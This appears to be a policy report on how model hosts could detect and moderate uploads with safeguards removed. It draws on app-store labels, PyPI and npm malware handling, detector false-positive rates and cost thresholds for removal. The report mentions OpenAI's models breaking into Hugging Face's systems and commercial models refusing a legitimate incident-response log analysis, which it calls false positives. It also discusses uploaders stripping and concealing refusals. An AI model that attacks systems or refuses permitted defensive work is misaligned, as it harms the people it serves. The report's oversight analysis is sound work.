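*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) tested an initial set of 4,986 popular free Android apps repeatedly over a year. In September 2023, 81% of those still available had at least one discrepancy between what the developer declared and what the app did. That figure overstates how many developers broke the rules, because the researchers counted an app as collecting data if it called a function that returned the data, whereas Google's form exempts data that never leave the phone. They measured sharing from network traffic and found that 44% of apps shared something their developers had not declared. Some of those transfers were exempt under Google's rules because the user had agreed to them.

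Other studies compare what developers say in two places. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps and compared them with the Google forms. About a third of the disclosures disagreed, and over 90% of apps had at least one inconsistency. The language model's mistakes alone could produce the second figure. The comparison covers 14 types of data for both collection and sharing, or 28 items per app. If a policy mentions about half of them, the model's published error rates imply a mistake on roughly 8% of items. An app with perfectly consistent documents would then have about a 90% chance of at least one false mismatch (1 − 0.92²⁸ ≈ 0.90, if the mistakes are independent). But an error rate of 8% is far too low to explain disagreement on a third of the disclosures.

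*Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024), a smaller study done by hand, supports this. It examined the forms of 70 apps and found that 37% denied sharing data although the app's own privacy policy indicated otherwise. Another 11% declared every type of data or nearly every purpose. Uploaders could likewise protect themselves by ticking every risk on a model host's form, and the host would learn nothing from their answers.

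Many of the errors are probably honest mistakes. App developers use other companies' code without knowing everything it does. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides from such companies on how to fill in the label and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), which drew on contact with more than 3,500 developers, found that they were still adjusting to Google's form ten months after the deadline. Someone who merges three models may likewise have no idea what data the makers of those models used.

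The errors also last if nobody acts on them. Arkalakis and colleagues found discrepancies in 3,363 apps in March 2023, and by June developers had corrected only 81 of them, or 2.4%. Over the same period, discrepancies appeared in 72 apps that had been accurate in March.

Answers on a model form could be more accurate than those on these privacy forms because the form could be much shorter, and most uploaders know whether they tried to remove a model's refusals. But a model uploader may have only a free account to lose, while app developers typically have a business to protect. The app figures are a reason to expect many wrong answers on any unchecked form, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

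### Whether to require statements

An unchecked denial is very weak evidence that an uploader has left a model's safeguards in place. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 uploaders have secretly removed safeguards, and that 9 of those 10 deny it, as do 99% of the others (all invented numbers). Of the 989 uploaders who deny it, 9 are lying, so a denial lowers the probability that an uploader has removed safeguards only from 1% to 0.9%. Requiring uploaders to sign their denials would not change this, because those who lie can also sign.

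A denial is more useful if the host checks it. A short refusal test can show that the statement is wrong, which gives the host a reason to act that doesn't depend on a disputed capability test. Since harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, the host should first ask for an explanation or a correction. A penalty for lying will matter most to people with an established account and many popular models. It will matter little to someone who can open a new account in a minute, although the host can still remove the file.

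Asking for a statement may also make careless uploaders check what they are publishing, but experience with app stores suggests that this benefit is small unless the host follows up.

The form would mainly burden honest uploaders, since dishonest ones would type whatever worked. Software can fill in much of it. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security company that worked on PyPI's system, explains that projects using the usual publishing tool get attestations by default. Training programs could likewise fill in the parent model, the merge recipe and the settings automatically, as one program in AISI's survey already does in part. The host could then require everyone to answer only two questions, about the parent and the safeguards, and ask for the rest if somebody makes a credible complaint.

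The most serious objection is that uploaders may be punished for being frank. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research finding that demand for apps fell when their labels disclosed sensitive data, and other research finding that few developers wrote labels voluntarily and that those forced to do so probably under-reported. Model uploaders have more mixed incentives. Many advertise that they have removed safeguards because this attracts downloads, and some may exaggerate. Such an admission is good evidence of what the uploader wants people to believe, but the host still needs the refusal test to know whether it is true.

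If a host removes every model whose uploader admits to a risk, and rarely checks the others, uploaders will soon stop admitting it. The thousands of models now tagged "uncensored" would lose the tag but stay online, and the host would have to find them by testing. The host can avoid some of this by applying the same rule to declared and undeclared changes, and treating concealment as an additional offence. An honest uploader would then never be worse off than someone who hid the same change and got caught. Uploaders who hide a change and are never caught would still have an advantage, so the host also has to test some of the models whose uploaders report no changes.

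## How software registries and malware collections handle similar reports

Software registries have dealt with dishonest uploaders for longer than model hosts have, and with very few staff. PyPI, the Python registry, gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). npm, the JavaScript registry, holds more than 3.57 million packages. Anyone can publish on either site, and some people publish malware, such as a package that steals passwords from whoever installs it. At the end of 2024, PyPI had one full-time security staff member, helped by volunteers.

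### Who reports malware and who checks it

People used to report malware to PyPI by email in any format, and administrators answered even duplicate reports (PyPI, *Inbound Malware Volume Report*, 2023). In March 2024, PyPI added a reporting button to each project's page. Only logged-in users can see it, which helps staff track reports and prevent abuse (PyPI, *Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). The form described in PyPI's *Reporting a security issue* asks for an explanation and a link to the exact lines of code that cause the problem, which an administrator reads before deciding on the report.

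The procedure at npm is similar. The reporter lists every affected version and describes what the malware does, with code examples if possible. If npm's staff confirm the report, they remove the package, put a security placeholder under its name and publish an advisory. An older npm blog post estimates that only about 20% of security reports went past the initial review, though most of those concerned accidental flaws.

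The link to the offending lines saves the most work, because an administrator can often use it to confirm the report in about a minute. A link to the uploader's description is just as useful in a complaint about a model's marketing. A complaint about capability has nothing equivalent to link to, because no particular line of a weights file contains the ability to write exploits. The closest substitute is an input that the host can rerun.

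People outside the registries do much of the searching for malware. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, found that security companies and independent researchers scan PyPI with their own tools, remove the false alarms and report the rest. They do this largely for publicity, and PyPI gets expert scanning for free. Model hosts already receive similar help, since AI Forensics tested Hugging Face's image tools without being asked. But few organisations have the resources to search for hazardous capability this way, because checking a model takes far more of them than checking a Python package.

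### Quarantine and response times

PyPI's administrators could once act on a report only by deleting the whole project. Deletion is very hard to undo, so they had to be sure first, and malware could stay up while they slept. In August 2024 they began using quarantine as well. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installation programs read, so users can't easily install it, and its owner can't change it. An administrator can later restore or delete it. The feature's developer designed the controls to work on a phone, because reports often arrive at night or on holidays.

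By the end of that year, the administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). The owner of the restored project had disguised its code, which PyPI forbids, and corrected this when staff contacted them. This is a very good record, but administrators had examined these projects and found them suspicious. We can infer little from it about how often quarantine would affect harmless uploads if the evidence were as ambiguous as a benchmark score.

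PyPI also planned to let reports trigger quarantine automatically. One proposal required two reports, at least one of them from an approved researcher. Ordinary users alone could not have triggered a quarantine, however many reported a project, which would have protected projects from organised groups of complainants.

An automatic version was running by March 2026, when attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases of two established packages, LiteLLM (a popular library for calling language models) and Telnyx (which connects programs to a telephone service).

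| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. Trusted reporters triggered the Telnyx quarantine without an administrator, but it came longer after the first report than the LiteLLM quarantine did, probably because the system had to wait for enough trusted reports. Automatic quarantine removes the delay while staff are asleep, but it still depends on someone noticing the problem.

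In one case on npm, acting on a warning took longer than detecting the threat. On 31 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library. *Three hours was the good outcome*, a post on the small security blog Patch Day Alert, reports that a security company's scanner flagged the malicious component within six minutes of its publication, but the Axios versions that used it stayed up for 2 hours and 54 minutes.

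Ordinary reports take longer. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports. Staff handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, while the most complex took up to four days. A model host might match these times for uploads openly advertised for attacks, since a moderator only has to read the page. But four days might not be enough to rent machines and test for a disputed capability.

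### Why PyPI switched off its own scanner

In 2020 PyPI began scanning new packages automatically for suspicious patterns, such as code that contacts the internet during installation. Administrators disabled the checks two years later because of false positives. Vu and colleagues interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and an academic researcher about what had gone wrong.

The interviewees said that an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at about a minute per alert. Administrators were already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, so the confirmed cases alone used up that time. PyPI reported removing more than 12,000 projects in 2022, or about 230 a week, which suggests a much heavier load. That count includes spam, and administrators may have removed many of the projects in batches.

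Vu and colleagues report that administrators considered a false positive rate of 0.01% too high. With 20,000 new releases a week, that rate would produce two false alarms a week. They wanted at most 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks. Two false alarms would add only two minutes of work a week, so that limit probably reflects a reluctance to receive automatic alerts at all. The figure also rests on very few interviews. Administrators worried less about missed malware, since they thought a skilled attacker would get past any scanner and many malicious packages had almost no real downloads.

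The available tools raised far too many false alarms. Vu and colleagues ran three of them on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. The best result came from PyPI's own checks on installation scripts, which still falsely flagged 14.9% of the random packages. At 20,000 releases a week, that rate would produce 2,980 false alarms and about 50 hours of review. When the tools scanned all the code, two of them flagged 96.6% of the popular packages, a higher share than they flagged of the malicious ones. Popular packages contain far more code, so they contain more that looks suspicious. One harmless package set off 124,267 alerts.

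Newer detectors are much better. *MalGuard* (2025) describes one that its developers ran on every package uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports results at several sensitivity levels for a detector run on 37 days of uploads.

| Detector and setting | Packages scanned | Malware found | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
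| MalGuard | 64,348 | 113 | unknown | 31 |
| Montaruli and colleagues, strict | 91,949 | 92 | 124 | 81 |
| Montaruli and colleagues, medium | 91,949 | 180 | 36 | 781 |
| Montaruli and colleagues, loose | 91,949 | 196 | 20 | 9,152 |

MalGuard's false positive rate comes to about 0.05%, and the strict setting's comes to about 0.09%. Both are well over a hundred times lower than the best rate from 2022, although the test packages were different. Both are still above the 0.01% that PyPI's administrators had rejected. The number of packages MalGuard missed is unknown because reviewers checked only those it flagged.

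Reviewing every alarm from Montaruli and colleagues' strict setting would take more than half an hour a week, which exceeds the 20-minute budget. The detector raised 173 alarms in 37 days, or about 33 a week, and an administrator can't tell which are false without reading them all. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the setting fits the budget, but they count only the time spent on false alarms, about 15 minutes. Some of the flagged packages would have reached the administrators anyway through other people's reports.

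The same detector suited a large company because the company used only 584 Python packages. These had 1,596 releases in the 37 days, so even the loose setting produced just 46 false alarms. A host could similarly use a sensitive test on the few uploads that somebody has complained about and a strict one on everything else.

At a 1% false positive rate, an earlier version of the detector found roughly 95% of the malware in a standard test collection but only 69% in live uploads. The classifiers that Africa and colleagues built for image adapters could show a similar drop on real uploads.

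Reviewers can remove the remaining errors if they have time. From March to June 2024, PyGuard's developers checked each of the detector's findings by hand before reporting 219 packages to PyPI, which confirmed and removed all of them. Other tools produced over 7,342 false positives in the same period, according to *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026). This result depended on both PyGuard and human review, so it doesn't show that PyPI could have let PyGuard delete packages by itself.

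### What code can do and what its author wants

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. It traces most of the tools' errors to the gap between what code can do and what it is meant to do. A program may run system commands to assemble its own files or to give an attacker control of the computer, and the function call looks the same in both cases.

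The tool Packj flags code that uses any of 56 sensitive functions. The version that reads packages without running them caught 98.7% of the malware but also flagged 86% of the harmless packages (6,234). IntelGuard caught 93.8% of the malware with only 108 false alarms. It gives a language model examples of similar known attacks, drawn from over 8,000 reports, and has the model judge whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose. Another tool used the same language model without the examples and caught only 44.4% of the malware.

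A model host that removed every model able to write exploits would repeat Packj's mistake. IntelGuard's approach is more promising for complaints about how an uploader presents a model, because the host can compare the description, the sample outputs and the uploader's other models with earlier cases. It would help less with a general coding model honestly described as "good at programming", because that description fits both harmless and harmful uses.

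Guo and colleagues also found that expert labels can be wrong. Three specialists reviewed 7,787 packages that earlier studies and public advisories had listed as malicious. For 1,367 of them, about 18%, no two of the three agreed that the package did anything recognisably malicious. A host should therefore review uploads that appear on another organisation's blocklist rather than delete them automatically.

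### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Some people upload attack code openly, for research. In March 2021 a security researcher used GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to publish a working demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were already using the same flaws to break into organisations. GitHub removed the code, and CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* describes the argument that followed.

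Critics objected that defenders need such code to understand an attack and test their own systems. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy accepted that attackers would get the code too but thought the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Others accused GitHub of a double standard for leaving up exploits for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, disagreed. He said he had seen GitHub remove code aimed at other companies' software, and he doubted that Microsoft was involved.

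In April 2021, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* presented a draft rule and asked for comments until 1 June. The draft distinguished "actively harmful content" from code "at rest", which is published for study and not being used to attack through the site. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* reported that many security researchers disliked the draft. Under the final version, announced on 4 June, GitHub leaves an exploit up unless the code or its repository is directly part of an active campaign, according to The Hacker News (2021).

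GitHub's current rule bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". Its examples include delivering malicious programs to victims and managing the servers that control infected computers. GitHub allows "dual-use" content, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, and supports posting it for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits.

PyPI adapted its *Acceptable Use Policy* from GitHub's but reversed the rule on dual-use content. It bans such content, including material for security research, because people use PyPI mainly to install and run code. PyPI may therefore forbid an exploit that GitHub allows. The difference is reasonable, since someone who mistypes a package name on PyPI could install the exploit by accident, while a visitor to GitHub usually has to go looking for it.

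Researchers publish models on Hugging Face for others to study, and companies' programs also download models from it automatically. Under GitHub's rule, a GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards would probably stay up as long as it had a plausible research use. Under PyPI's rule, a derivative built for offensive security would be removed, even if security researchers had made it for their own work. A model host has to choose between these rules and say which it chose, because the word "malicious" is consistent with either.

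GitHub's test would also be hard to apply to models. If an attacker's malware fetches files from a repository during a campaign, GitHub can see the requests and investigators can trace them. Someone who downloads a model once and runs it at home leaves no such trail, so a host that waited for proof of an active campaign would almost never remove anything. Keeping an exploit for a particular flaw off a popular site for a few weeks can help because the exploit loses much of its value as organisations install the fix, but there is no comparable point at which a model that finds new flaws becomes mostly harmless.

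### Collections that keep malware on purpose

Researchers and antivirus companies need real malware to test their detectors, so several organisations collect it. VirusTotal, owned by Google, runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus programs. Anyone can submit a file and see the results, but only paying customers and approved researchers can download what others have submitted. MalwareBazaar, run by the abuse.ch project, shares samples with the security community for free.

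Academic collections also vary in how much access they give. Vu and colleagues took their malicious packages from two collections that release samples only on request, to prevent misuse. Guo and colleagues examined eleven npm datasets, five of which let researchers download the packages' code along with their versions and dates.

Controlled access limits who gets a sample from the collection, but other copies may be easy to find. Guo and colleagues searched mirrors, which are sites that copy a registry's contents, and recovered 4,547 malicious package versions that npm had deleted. PyGuard's developers found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors. They told the mirrors' operators about their new finds only after PyPI had removed the packages, so that the warning would not reach the public while PyPI still offered them.

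If a model host deletes every copy of a disputed upload, nobody can later check whether the decision was right or use the file to improve a test. It could instead keep a private copy, as restricted malware collections do, and give access to evaluators whose identity and purpose it has verified. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed such an arrangement to test their method on real abuse-imagery adapters. Keeping a copy of that kind of material may be illegal, and the host should follow the authorities' instructions.

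A leak from a collection of removed models could be worse than a leak of old malware. Antivirus programs usually recognise a known malware sample, so a thief would have to alter it before using it. A stolen model would work as well as it did when the host removed it. The host should therefore restrict access more tightly than is typical for malware collections, and has little reason to keep a copy if the parent model and a written record are enough to reproduce the case.

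### What scans of model files detect

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face checks every uploaded file for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and looks for passwords and keys that uploaders have published by mistake. It also uses scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle, another large host, doesn't publicly document any scanning of users' models for malware.

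These scans matter because some model files contain more than numbers. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add one that runs their own program as soon as someone loads the model. Hugging Face's pickle scan lists the suspicious software components that a file uses. Other models come with separate Python code because their design is too new for standard software to run. Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with such code on five hosts. If a user agrees to trust the code, it runs with the same access to the computer as the user's other programs.

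Like the npm tools, the scanner can detect what a model file is able to do but not what its creator intended. A suspicious component therefore doesn't prove an attack, since a harmless model may need it for an unusual design. A model can also pass the scan and still be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run an attacker's code, all in loading methods that their developers had promoted as secure. One was the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular toolkit for building models.

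All these scans look for code that attacks the person who downloads the file, not for knowledge that would help that person attack somebody else. A model that is excellent at writing exploits could pass every scan, and a toy model could fail because someone had attached a password stealer. Scan results are therefore not evidence about a model's abilities, whether a complainant cites a warning or an uploader cites a clean scan.

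Users may take a clean malware scan as a judgement about what the model can do. In a survey of people who work with machine learning, Digregorio and colleagues found that security-related wording strongly influenced how safe respondents felt. A host should therefore label a clean result "no known malware found in the files" rather than show a green tick marked "safe".

### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

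An analyst can run a suspicious package on an isolated machine and watch it collect passwords and send them to a stranger. The package would do much the same to anyone who installed it. A model, however, produces text or actions in response to the analyst's requests, and the harm depends on who else might ask, what they want, and whether they have the skill and equipment to use the answer. The novices in the laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues describe gained little from models, but a specialist might have gained much more.

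Judging a package therefore takes much less work than judging a capability. The three specialists who reviewed 7,787 npm packages spent about 287 hours, or just over two minutes per package, with software pointing them to the suspicious lines. All three agreed in 97.4% of cases. Experts haven't labelled each model in any comparable collection as dangerous or harmless, so a host can't measure its false positive rate the way Montaruli and colleagues could.

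Malware also harms people who don't want it, so they are willing to help. PyPI advises developers to set their software to ignore releases less than, say, three days old, because someone will often have reported a malicious one by then. Developers benefit from this delay, but a person who wants an unrestricted model for an attack would turn such a setting off and see a warning label as a reason to download the model. A host can use warnings to protect users from trojans, but it has to restrict the download itself to keep a hazardous capability from someone who wants it.

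Model hosts could more easily adopt the registries' practice of sharing what they find. PyPI's two incidents in March 2026 each received a numbered public advisory, PYSEC-2026-2 and PYSEC-2026-3, so that others could refer to the same problem. GitHub once issued malware advisories only for npm but now also draws on the OpenSSF's collection of reports about other registries (GitHub, *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*). Model hosts could give each confirmed case a number and attach the file's hash. Since compressing a model changes its hash, they would also need a fingerprint of the kind modelDNA makes to recognise copies. Each entry should state the established finding, such as "refuses 2 of 30 requests that its parent refuses", because a host with a different policy can use that but can't do much with the word "dangerous".

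Any such system will have to keep up as uploaders adapt to it. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of npm malware made no attempt to evade detection, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Uploaders who now tag their models "uncensored" would likewise have a reason to hide that the models are uncensored if hosts began to act on the tag. Detectors can also go out of date without anyone trying to evade them. One detector caught 87% of npm malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, mainly because attackers had begun writing shorter, simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages.

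## What wrong decisions cost and where to set the threshold

A host that makes its checks stricter to let fewer dangerous models through will usually flag more harmless ones too. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the test and on how many of the uploads are dangerous.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 disputed uploads are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (all invented numbers). The test sounds accurate, but it would flag 18 dangerous uploads and 49 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) would be correct.

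The base rate, the share of examined uploads that are dangerous, is 2% in this example. If it were 20%, the same test would produce 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be correct. Whatever the base rate, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Here it raises them from 20:980 to 18:49.

A second test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the probability from 27% to 87%, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the uploader trained the model on leaked benchmark questions, two tests that share those questions provide little more evidence than one.

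Nobody seems to have measured what share of complaints about capability are true. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives some idea of how unreliable simple signals are. It searched Hugging Face, mostly by keyword, for models without safeguards and found 17,727 candidates. A language model rejected 30.3% of them as false hits. No human checked its decisions, so the true share could be higher or lower. The language model also only had to judge whether a repository was connected with removing safeguards, which is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous.

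False alarms are a much bigger problem for a host that scans everything. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, scanning 2.9 million repositories would flag about 2,900 harmless uploads. A moderator would need 1,450 hours to review them at half an hour each, and serious evaluations at $5,000 each would cost $14.5 million. PyPI gave up its own scanner because of false alarms, even though its administrators could check an alert in about a minute.

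Real base rates can be tiny. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes the November scan of all 3.27 million public repositories, which found five GGUF models carrying hidden malware. A scanner with a 0.1% false positive rate would have raised about 226 false alarms on the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. Even a poor complaint is useful, partly because it directs the host to a group of uploads with a higher base rate.

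### The threshold for acting

It can still make sense to act on flags that are usually wrong, if missing a dangerous upload costs enough. Let p be the probability that an upload is dangerous, C₁ the cost of removing a harmless upload (a false positive), and C₂ the cost of leaving a dangerous one up (a false negative). Removal has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and leaving the upload alone has an expected cost of pC₂. Removal is the better choice when

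p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

With invented costs of $10,000 for a wrongful removal and $50,000 for a miss, the threshold is one sixth, or about 17%. The flagged uploads in the example are above it, at 27%. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold would be 50% and the host should leave the uploads up.

A host that can't put a figure on either cost can instead work out how much worse a miss would have to be than a wrongful removal to justify removing the model. At a probability of 27%, removal is right if a miss is more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times as bad as a wrongful removal. Moderators who would never agree on dollar amounts may agree on whether a miss is that much worse.

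The host can use the same costs to decide when another test is worth paying for. Removing an upload with a 27% chance of being dangerous has an expected cost of about $7,300. If the host first ran a second, independent test with the same error rates and followed its result, the expected cost would fall to about $1,700. The second test is therefore worth up to $5,600, which barely justifies a $5,000 evaluation. At 2% or 95%, the evaluation would not be worth the money, because the host is already unlikely to be wrong.

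C₂ should include only the harm that removal would prevent, which may be small if an equally capable parent stays online. Copies of the model reduce the harm prevented further. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face, about 2.4 for each original, and concluded that taking down an original does little to reduce supply. This is a fair criticism of a host that removes only the original, but Hugging Face could trace the copies by lineage and decide on them together. It cannot remove copies on other sites, such as the model registry Ollama.

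Closing the accounts that make uncensored copies would be quicker, since three accounts produced 52% of them. However, one of the three had published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of those as uncensored copies. Closing that account would take down about 70 other models for each uncensored copy.

### Measures the host can undo

A mistaken quarantine harms an uploader much less than a mistaken deletion. Quarantine also prevents less harm than deletion when the upload is dangerous, because it is temporary. If a measure does harm c when the upload is harmless and prevents harm b when it is dangerous, the measure is justified when the probability that the upload is dangerous exceeds c / (c + b).

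Suppose a week's quarantine costs a harmless uploader $500 and prevents $5,000 of the $50,000 in harm that a dangerous upload would do. The threshold is then 500/5,500, or 9%, so an upload with a 12% chance of being dangerous would qualify for quarantine but not for deletion. The threshold is lower than for deletion because quarantine costs a harmless uploader one-twentieth as much but prevents one-tenth as much harm. If the week prevented just $2,500 of harm, the threshold would be 17%, the same as for deletion. A quarantine that lasts months costs the uploader nearly as much as deletion, so a host that uses the lower threshold has to finish its examination quickly.

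Developers face a similar choice before they release a model. Axios reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai could end the delay at any time but could not undo the release. The delay may have achieved less than it seems because, as Baptista and Chen report, the safeguards included systems that screened requests and monitored the model's work, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

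### When one cost could be catastrophic

The rule gives little guidance on a model that might help someone start an epidemic. If a wrongful removal costs $10,000, the threshold depends on the cost of a miss as follows:

| Cost of a miss (invented) | Remove if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| $30,000 | 25% |
| $1 million | 1% |
| $1 billion | 0.001% |

No test a host could run can distinguish a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.1%. At the lowest threshold, the host would have to remove almost every capable model, since it could never be 99.999% sure that a model was harmless.

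Averaging over the possible costs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a host thinks a miss would cost $100,000 with 99% probability and $10 billion with 1% probability. The average is about $100 million, nearly all of it from the $10 billion case, and the threshold is about 0.01%. If the host lowered its guess from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold would rise tenfold. The decision would depend almost entirely on a probability for which the host has no evidence.

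A wrongful removal can also do great harm, for instance if a hospital under attack could not get the model its security team needed. That harm is probably smaller than the harm from an epidemic, but the host would be guessing at the size of both.

It is probably better to set a rule for such cases in advance, for example that the host will quarantine a model and have a specialist review it after any credible claim about biological weapons. The host would still have to define "credible", or a complainant could get any biological model taken down by describing a terrible outcome. The host should also consider whether removing the model would prevent the catastrophe, since the model it was derived from may have the same ability.

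### Who pays for a wrongful removal

Hugging Face staff needed an open model in July 2026 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. They first sent the material to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked it because it contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

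Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

The refusals were false positives, caused by safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adjusting how often its safeguards make this mistake. A host that removes models for their hacking ability alone could make the same mistake. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, so it would have been among the first models removed. The version that staff used was a derivative, a compressed copy that Nvidia published, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

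But nobody had removed the safeguards from that copy, as far as the published accounts show. The case is therefore good evidence that capable open models and their compressed copies help defenders, but much weaker evidence that defenders need copies with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Others drew stronger conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his account of what happened is specific and nobody seems to have disputed it.

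Defenders have alternatives to open models. According to Techzine, Anthropic and OpenAI offer models without these guardrails to partners in their security programmes. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider's real difficulty was verifying who was asking. With proof that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems, the provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops technology for this kind of proof. Either approach would reduce the need for open models, but a security team would have to arrange access before an attack, and a small team might not qualify.

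*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, advises security teams to have an open model running on their own machines in advance. A team that has done so can keep using its copy after a host removes the model, so wrongful removal does more harm to a team that starts looking for a model only when an attack is under way.

The same is true of developers. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that automated build systems download some models repeatedly. Removing a model would break programs that fetch it each time they start, but would not affect a company that keeps its own copy. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, 30% of them powered by a single model family. If every host removed that family, about 500 applications would be affected. Hugging Face alone could not have that effect, because only 14% of the applications'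 instructions mention downloading directly from it, while 43% mention Ollama.

Researchers lose models they study. After someone publishes measurements of an altered model, others need access to that same model to repeat the work, because a replacement made by the same method may behave differently.

### Who pays for a missed danger

People harmed by a dangerous model that a host failed to catch usually have no connection with the host and may never learn which model the attacker used. Hugging Face had detailed logs of its own breach but could not identify the models responsible until OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own on 21 July. A host therefore hears about a wrongful removal from an angry uploader, often within hours, but rarely hears about a dangerous model it failed to catch. If it adjusted its threshold in response to complaints, it would probably leave too much online.

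People who download uncensored models can be victims too. All five models with hidden malware were advertised as uncensored, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup.

A host that decides late can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average, but even a model with a few hundred downloads has spread beyond the host's control. Hugging Face had marked 16.52% of the uncensored models as not suitable for all audiences. The unmarked models aren't necessarily oversights, since an uncensored model may be weak or comply with the rules.

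In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block the distribution of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards, as Forlini recounts. By July, Hugging Face's staff were able to try Fable for their investigation. The authorities could act on uncertain evidence because they could reverse the block, and it applied to people who were already using the models. A host can also restore an upload it has removed, but the removal affects only people who have not yet downloaded the model.

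The cost of a miss also grows with capability. A hundred copies of a model do little harm if it writes poor exploits but may do a lot if it writes good ones. If the cost of a miss doubled from $50,000 to $100,000, the threshold in the invented example would fall from 17% to 9%. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, so a host that set its threshold in 2025 has good reason to review it.

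Two things weaken the case for lowering the threshold. A derivative adds less risk as new open models catch up with it. Defenders can also use the better models to find and fix flaws, which makes old copies less useful for attacks. The threshold should therefore fall most for uploads that can do something no other available model can.

### The dispute over safeguard-removed models

In November 2026, four people gave their views to Transformer, the publication for which Stokel-Walker investigated Hugging Face's models. They disagree about both the facts and how much risk is acceptable.

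Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that removes refusals, calls safety training "censorship". He says most of the demand for altered models comes from legitimate research, according to a summary of 何's (2026) article *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. If he is right, wrongful removals are common and harm legitimate research.

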